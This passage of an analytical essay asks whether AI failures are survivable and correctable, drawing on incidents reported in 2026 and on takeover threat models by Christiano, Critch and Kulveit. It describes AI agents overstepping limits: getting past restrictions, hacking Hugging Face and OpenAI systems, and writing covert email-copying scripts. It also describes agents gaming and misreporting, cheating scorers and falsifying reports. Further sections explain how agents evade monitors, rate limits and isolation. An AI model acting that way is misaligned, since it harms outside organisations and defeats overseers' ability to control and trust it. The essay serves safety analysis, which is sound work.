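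The essay also argues that OpenAI uses "continuous" to suggest slow, manageable change, even though OpenAI predicts that the world after AGI will differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s, and that this transformation will start within a few years. It notes that in 2023 OpenAI said its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence because they relied on human supervision, and people couldn't reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves.

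### When lessons transfer

Lessons about misuse should carry over better than lessons about scheming. People who want a model's help with a crime have reason to try now, so developers see their methods early and can track how they change, while a scheming model has a reason to hold back. But even lessons about misuse can be narrow. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users were still getting around the refusals by asking in Portuguese.

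Lessons from a weaker model are most likely to hold for a stronger one when:

- Both models go wrong for the same reason. Barak notes that developers can often trace cheating to a particular part of training, such as rewards for passing coding tests. They can then expect it in the next model trained that way, but less confidently after a change of method.
- The weaker model had a real opportunity to misbehave, or believed that it had one, and something to gain from it.
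- The test can distinguish a cured model from one that hides the fault. Researchers can check this by planting a fault in a model and asking colleagues to find it.
- The repair works outside the cases in which people discovered the problem, including in other languages and on longer tasks.
- The last model that could have revealed the fault is only slightly weaker than the first that could do irreparable harm.
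- Developers have time to find the cause and test a repair before the next model arrives. If that takes nine months and a new model appears every six, they will always be repairing a model they have already replaced.

While the stakes are low, developers can partly measure whether lessons carry over to stronger models. Before training model *n* + 1, they could use the earlier models to predict how often it will deceive users, cheat on tasks or exceed its instructions, and publish the forecast. Accurate forecasts across several generations and a change of training method would be good evidence that lessons transfer over that range. They would be weaker evidence about models above X, because a model that had learned to hide its misbehavior would also match a forecast of zero.

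## What the incidents of 2026 show about correcting mistakes

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things their developers had not authorised, sometimes on other organisations' computers. These incidents are the best available test of the last two steps of the reassuring argument, that failures are survivable and that people notice and correct them.

To learn from a failure, somebody has to detect it, disclose it, diagnose its cause and make a repair that stops it from recurring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly divides the company's response into detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, then external reporting. A company can complete some of these stages and fail at others. If it repairs a fault without disclosing it, for example, its rivals may make the same mistake.

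### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a failure that went through nearly every stage. OpenAI had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The company allowed limited, monitored use of the model internally. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

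In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. But the contest's instructions called for a public submission, and the model followed those instead, after spending an hour getting past the restrictions that should have prevented it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The harm was trivial, but closing the submission could not undo the disclosure.

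In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and openly told the user it was trying to get around the check. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that approved or blocked actions one at a time was not enough.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering its instructions during long runs, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. Then it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.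 In one of the missed actions, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behaviour in advance, and that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

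This case is a good example of learning from failure, because OpenAI found the problem itself and changed the model before giving more people access. But the evidence comes only from OpenAI, and a few weeks without incident are reassuring only if the new monitor would have detected one. The case also supports cautious internal use more than public release, since the failures appeared before any customer had the model.

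### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

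Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it caught and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an autonomous agent system had attacked it but not which model powered the system. Commercial AI services were little help to its investigators because the services' safeguards couldn't tell incident responders from attackers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own hardware to reconstruct about 17,600 events.

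OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July because agents had also broken into the company's internal systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. The next day the two companies compared notes and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

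There had been earlier signs, which OpenAI lists in its technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, rebuilt it with tighter controls and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

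Agents regained internet access on 8 July, about two days after the rebuilt service came online, and set up a new message board later that day. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

People at OpenAI had detected parts of the problem more than six weeks before the attack. But the leaders responding to the July break-in did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The first repair fixed the security holes they knew about and left the agents' behaviour unchanged.

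California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, which doesn't match OpenAI's account of its own alarm on 19 July. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

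### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to pass a test, part of which was probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board.

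OpenAI also found similar behaviour in old training records. During runs that contributed to the main model, agents had cheated in increasingly complex ways and shared more information with each other. Some of the cheats had earned high scores, which made the model more likely to try them again.

OpenAI and METR emphasise different motives in their investigations of the incident. OpenAI describes looking for answers online as a primary driver. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had found a general way to produce the required answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

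Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and METR's report describes the limits of what they learned. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI and the planned repairs were out of scope. The investigators read from a set of about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

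### What OpenAI stopped and repaired

OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests shortly after the alarm and blocked them completely on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. It quarantined the main model's weights and delayed other training. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

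The longer-term fixes address the delays in June and July. OpenAI expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In July the alarm came eight days after the breach began. The agents needed less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several clusters.

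That claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, so the incident isn't a fair test of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar failure. The agents also made detection easier by writing openly about what they were doing. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, though they did try to deceive the automated scorer. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the records its graders and monitors ultimately see. A stronger model might also hide its reasoning.

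OpenAI already had some of the safeguards it needed but had not used them in these tests. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the agents' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. Its monitoring had also concentrated on staff who used models for coding. A fix can work well where people first noticed a problem and still not be applied where the problem does the most damage.

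Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If training still rewards agents for getting around restrictions, each new barrier gives them more practice at doing so.

### How long the public waited

Reports of other incidents followed. OpenAI's agents and models caused most of those with published dates, but other companies had failures too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes misconfigured tests that went back to April.

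| Incident | Occurred | Developer detected it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model exceeds its instructions | At least several weeks before 20 July | At least several weeks before 20 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI agents use a message board in training | From 12 May | Late May, by one team | August |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, with the link found on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
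| OpenAI model makes an unauthorised cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with posts | Not established | Weeks before the disclosure | 4 September by researchers, 5 September by OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations in tests | From April | Not established | 30 July |
| Breaches in Google's tests | Not established | Not established | Not established |
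| Access to a Medicare portal | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | Not established | By 25 September |
| OpenAI's automated grader tries to upload false reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October |
| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email secretly | A few weeks before 18 November | Not established | 18 November |

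Outsiders revealed the wiki incident. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but agents' posts on a wiki are not clearly either.

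OpenAI published a disclosure framework on 16 September and promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain" (quoted in Reuters, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). It released the first six reports the next day (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October there were 19 reports, most of them about events in May or June. The four most recently disclosed incidents all took place in June, but OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

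The growing list shows that many failures had gone unnoticed. Much of it comes from OpenAI searching its old records, as a company that wants to learn should, so it doesn't show that failures became more common after the repairs. The list may also be far from complete. California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though that count may use a different definition of an incident.

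Disclosure seems to have become faster. The public learned of the September and early October incidents within days, compared with about 16 weeks for the cryptocurrency payment. But an October failure that takes three months to detect would not yet be on the list, so for a while the recent record will look better than it is.

These delays matter for OpenAI's own view of safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared making society resilient to AI with making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Car makers and governments could learn from crashes because anyone could see them, but only OpenAI could see most of the incidents on its list.

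### What happened after the repairs

Some failures came after OpenAI described its repairs on 26 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The incident resembled the failures of May and July, though OpenAI was still introducing some of its new network controls. OpenAI stopped the training run, and by 25 September it had paused all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents probing US government websites over the summer.

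Three days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is the strongest evidence that companies can act on what they learn, because OpenAI gave up a release before the model had harmed any customer. But OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only 50 days after the report, and the launch alone doesn't show that it had fixed the fault.

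The two later incidents in the table did less harm but involved parts of the safety work. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. OpenAI relies on such graders to discourage bad behaviour during training, but they had already proved unreliable. In one case in June, a model took 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, and the grader marked some of the model's responses correct.

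The email incident may have been a side effect of fixing another problem. An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as saying it suspects, but is not sure, that the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads.

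By this point, people could also be too quick to blame AI. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and the companies found ordinary technical faults instead.

### Why the damage was limited

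Every incident with a known outcome was survivable. Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its stolen credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

That was partly because the agents were trying to cheat on a test. They had gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private source code, and many organisations download models from the company. Agents trying to cause harm could have done much more with the same access. The attack therefore shows that the world can survive a large group of agents trying to cheat on a test, but not that it can survive agents this capable whatever their aims.

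OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", meaning a survivable failure that reveals a larger danger. One of the outside investigators agreed, but wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get".

### Repairs compared with new models

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and launched GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that. At that pace, a fix that takes longer than two or three months is finished only after the next flagship model is out.

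The cryptocurrency payment involved a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family. OpenAI took at least 67 days to discover the payment, and by the time the public heard of it, the company's flagship was GPT-6 Astra. For the message board and unauthorised internet access, three months passed between the first observation in late May and the repairs that OpenAI described in late August, but only 37 of those days came after OpenAI had connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Most of the delay came from not recognising that the problem was serious, and once OpenAI understood this, it responded faster than it released new models.

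New models can also inherit a problem faster than public releases suggest. On 19 July, before OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. This model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI had trained it differently.

In September, Amodei argued for slower development and wrote that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He gave this as a possibility, not a forecast. If he is right about the timing and each correction takes three months, as this one did, companies would have time for two to four corrections. If each took 37 days, they would have time for five to ten, but only if somebody recognised each failure as soon as it happened.

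## How failures can spread without any single dominant system

OpenAI could switch off its rogue agents in 2026 because they were part of a hacking test and nobody depended on them. Switching off AI systems that run payments, hospitals and power grids could do more harm than the original fault. As AI takes over more of this work, people could lose the ability to recover from its failures, even if many companies' models stay about equally good. So it is only partly reassuring that Kokotajlo has backed away from his claim that a leader would probably keep its lead.

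### Two failures without a takeover by one system

Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff many gradualists use, also described how one could end badly. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes a gradual failure and a sudden one, and rejects the usual picture of one malicious system quickly gaining a decisive advantage.

The gradual failure comes from training AI by trial and error, which works best for goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, or to persuade somebody than to help them work out what is true. A police force that relied on such a system might suppress complaints. For a while, people would notice, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. Eventually the systems would become too complex for people to supervise, so AI would take over supervising them, and it would again pursue something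 measurable.

There might never be a day when most people agreed that something had gone wrong. Many would be getting richer, and the loss of control would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

The sudden failure involves systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, because behaving well is a good way to get more responsibility. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce one. He is somewhat reassured that developers modify successful systems gradually, because a crude attempt to gain influence might then score badly and disappear early. But if many such systems survived training, they would have reason to stay useful only as long as people could recover from losing them.

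Christiano expects the breakdown to come when society is already weakened, for instance by a war or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail, and the disruption puts others into conditions unlike those in their training, so they fail too. Frightened people make things worse. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one the influence-seeking systems would still be running, and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

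He also thinks there might be little warning. Governments may not pay for expensive precautions until they see a clear warning shot, but if companies are good at fixing small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one. Boaz Barak, by contrast, expects harms to grow visibly from one model to the next.

People also could not go back to doing the work themselves. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from trying to take it back.

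### Competition with nobody in charge

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, puts more of the blame on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that they automate most of their own jobs, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading with each other faster than human-run banks can handle, and they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

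People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether they still serve anybody. By the time everyone agrees that the companies serve no one, their facilities are well defended and people need them to live. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

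Critch describes different versions of the story that end the same way. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow so fast that stricter ones give in or fall behind. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever people, companies or machines carry out each step. Fixing one company's AI would achieve little, because its competitors would keep the process going. Critch would also try to reduce the competitive pressure and make it easier for companies to cooperate.

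One objection is that these systems are failing their owners. An AI chief executive that really served its shareholders would warn them about what was coming and work as hard to secure drinking water as to build factories. Keeping people alive would cost such a rich economy very little, so a company that did it would hardly fall behind.

Critch replies that AI can serve its owners well but not perfectly. A board that fears being too slow tells its AI to stop checking in. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they never reach an agreement. The objection is a good reason to think extinction is much less likely if developers learn to align AI very well. It is a weaker reason if they align it only roughly and companies remain bad at making agreements.

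### Whether people would notice and resist

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people's interests largely because they can't run without people. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and depend little on taxing its citizens, as some oil states do. People could lose their influence this way without any AI system disobeying its owner.

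Using one institution to correct another can shift the problem instead of solving it. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everybody an income. People are no longer poor, but they now depend on the government for money, while the government hardly depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. In their milder scenario, people remain prosperous but have less and less say. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

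Slow damage can also end in a sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risks, which come from one abrupt, large-scale event, from "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until something sets off a collapse from which it can't recover. "Decisive" here describes the event, not an advantage over rivals. In her example of accumulative risk, set in 2040, manipulation, hacking, surveillance and unemployment make each other worse.

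A hypothetical example shows how survivable failures could add up. Suppose society starts with 100 points of resilience, each disruption removes 10, and society regains one point a month. If disruptions come once a year, it recovers fully between them. If they come every six months, it loses a net four points each time and has 52 left after six years. A 60-point shock, which society could have survived at the start, would then exceed its remaining resilience.

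Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People have often organised against technologies they disliked, and he finds it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. There has already been some violence. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), mentions shots fired at an Indianapolis councilman's home, apparently by an opponent of data centers.

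Jedlička is right that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely. But he also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict, so resistance wouldn't necessarily make the transition safe. Resistance also has to come early, because workers can't put pressure on an employer by striking once they have been replaced.

### Why incident records miss a shared fault

Suppose 1,000 services each have a 1% chance of failing in any month. The expected number of failures is 10 a month, whether the services fail independently or all run on the same model.

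If the 1,000 services fail independently, between four and 16 of them fail in nearly every month, and the chance that all of them fail together is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. If they share a model and fail only when it does, nothing goes wrong in 99% of months, and in the other 1% all 1,000 fail at once. The shared model has a 55% chance of going five years without a failure, while the independent services would fail about 600 times in that period, so someone who judged the two arrangements by their records could easily choose the dangerous one.

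Real services have both individual and shared faults. Suppose each service still has its own 1% chance of failing, and there is also a 0.1% chance each month that the shared model takes down all of them. The services then have an 89% chance of going ten years without all failing at once. In that time, engineers could investigate all of the roughly 1,200 individual failures and repair every cause without learning anything about the shared fault.

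People may not recognise a shared fault even when it appears. *Scaling sameness*, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes how agents built on one model can all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, which looks like agreement to the people supervising them.

Safeguards can share faults too. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that several layers of protection help only to the extent that the layers fail in different circumstances. If three safeguards each independently miss 10% of dangerous actions, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same actions, one in ten does. A company that uses a model to monitor copies of that model should expect their failures to overlap somewhat.

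### How quickly a failure can outrun the repairs

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest computer outages in history by sending a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. According to the company's analysis, the computers crashed because the update made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st input value when it had received only 20.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million computers by then. Many of them couldn't stay on long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost services, although none of them had made a mistake. Ten days later, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its software on Windows machines was running again. Jackson uses the outage as an example of how one company's error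 can spread through its customers.

The outage was survivable partly because it was obvious, it affected fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, and technicians didn't need the broken machines to make repairs. If a widely used AI model failed, the people making repairs might be relying on the same model for their work.

CrowdStrike's fault came from a central update and couldn't copy itself. A failure that passes from one system to another starts smaller, but it can grow faster than anyone can repair it. Suppose it begins in one system and the number affected doubles every hour. After 12 hours, 4,096 systems are affected, and a team that can repair 5,000 an hour could fix them all in less than an hour. After 24 hours, about 16.8 million are affected, and the team could not catch up because the failure would spread to another 16.8 million in the next hour.

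If safeguards slowed the spread so that the number of affected systems doubled every two hours, only 4,096 would be affected after 24 hours. In this example, halving the speed of the spread has the same effect as detecting the failure 12 hours sooner. Real failures eventually slow down as they run out of vulnerable systems, but most of the damage may have happened by then.

### Experiments on spread between agents

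Researchers have watched errors spread through small groups of AI agents. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in a team of agents and tracked how many came to accept it. They counted an agent that repeated the claim or relied on it, but not one that rejected it. Most of the agents had accepted the claim by the end, however the team communicated:

| How the agents communicated | Average share that accepted the error |
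|---|---|
| Through a central agent | 100% |
| Through a decentralised network | 98% |
| In layers, with each passing work to the next | 92% |
| In layers, with communication within each layer as well | 82% |

They also worked out when a small error will begin to grow:

βρ > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent holding the error passes it to a reader in one round of messages, δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in that round, and ρ measures how densely the messages connect the agents. If five agents all read each other, ρ is 4. For the decentralised network, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With those values and a ρ of 4, βρ is about 1.5, roughly 60 times δ.

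Even if the five agents dropped the error half the time, β would have to fall below 12.5% to stop the error from growing. With 51 agents that all read each other, β would have to fall below 1%. Adding connections makes an error much harder to contain unless the agents also become better at checking what they read. Xie and colleagues planted the errors, so their results show how far an error can travel but not how often errors arise.

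*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains why agents are so easily misled. Agents use each other's statements as premises and treat repetition as support. They also store unchecked claims in shared memory, where other agents find them later.

Agents' mistakes also tend to occur together. In the debates studied in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents that ignored a software tool's result went on to agree too early 70.7% of the time, 1.37 times the rate in comparable debates. After agreeing too early, they ignored a tool's result 11.6% of the time, nearly 2.8 times the usual rate. A hard question might cause both mistakes, so these figures don't prove that one leads to the other. Agents recovered better in debates about medical questions, where they discussed more evidence, than in debates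 about ethics.

The same researchers tried to predict failures one round ahead, with poor results. Simple rules caught most failures only because they raised an alarm in almost every debate. A language model judge was close to chance at predicting premature agreement.

Bad behaviour, like false beliefs, can spread between models. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that models drifted towards antisocial behaviour, without further training, as they played repeated three-player games in which each player could gain by acting against the group. Repeating the models' original instructions often made this worse, but a technique that reinforced their existing traits reduced it. Betraying other players is a normal way to play such games, so this is only weak evidence about how models would treat people.

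### Which defences work against deliberate cooperation

Jackson sets aside human extinction and asks how companies and countries could live with frequent smaller AI accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because separate faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the effects spread before anyone understands them. If that is true of AI, people need ways to contain accidents and recover from them, as well as ways to prevent them.

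Some of his proposals are simple. A company can limit how many orders an agent places each hour, so that an agent that tries to order thousands of parts instead of one does little damage. Operators of power grids and other infrastructure can keep older or manual ways of running them. Data centers need a way to stop one customer's AI without switching off everyone else's, which their present design makes difficult. Emergency services need to know in advance whether they have the legal power to disconnect a data center.

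Xie and colleagues built software that traces how each claim passes between agents in a team and intervenes when an error starts to spread. It kept the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, recommends automated monitors that watch agents as they act and either stop them or alert a person.

These measures are mainly for accidents. Some would also help against systems that cooperate deliberately, but only under stricter conditions:

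| Measure | Against accidents | Against deliberate cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Varied suppliers | Helps if the models really are different | Helps if the systems have conflicting aims and can't make a deal |
| Isolation | Stops faults from spreading through the connections it cuts | Works only if the systems can't find another way to communicate |
| Rate limits and automatic cut-offs | Very useful when a fault causes unusual activity | Weak if the systems know the limits, and useless if they control the switch |
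| AI monitors | Useful if they don't share the agents' blind spots | Unreliable if the agents can fool them or win their help |
| Manual fallback | Keeps essential services going during repairs | Works if people still have the skills and equipment, and the systems can't interfere |

Organizations that buy AI products can get less variety than they expect. A hospital might use five products from five companies without knowing that all five run on the same model. Even separately trained models may share faults if their developers trained them on the same leading model's outputs.

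Agents can easily get around rate limits by sharing work. If each of 1,000 agents may take 100 actions an hour, together they can take 100,000 an hour without any single agent looking unusual. Isolation can also fail. The supposedly separate agents that attacked Hugging Face built themselves a message board.

Christiano worries that people can suppress influence-seeking systems only while they, or their tools, understand more than those systems do. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the monitors must also be AI, and their training may make them seek influence too.

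Manual fallback is the most dependable of these measures, because it doesn't require anyone to know the AI systems' goals. It is also expensive, because staff have to practise methods they rarely use and a company has to maintain equipment that its competitors have scrapped. Christiano thinks reducing people's dependence on fragile machines would take an explicit, large-scale effort.

Jackson thinks competition could sometimes reward that effort. In his illustration, a country that gets advanced AI later than its rival but has 5% lower costs from AI accidents (a made-up figure) eventually overtakes it. The reward depends on careless companies paying for their own accidents, but Jackson acknowledges that much of the damage can fall on others. A company may also decide not to protect itself if it expects to suffer from its neighbours' failures anyway.

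Cut-offs and backups do little about the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the services may be working well while people lose their say over them. A government would need to notice the change and protect people's bargaining power while they still had some. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They also say that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough.
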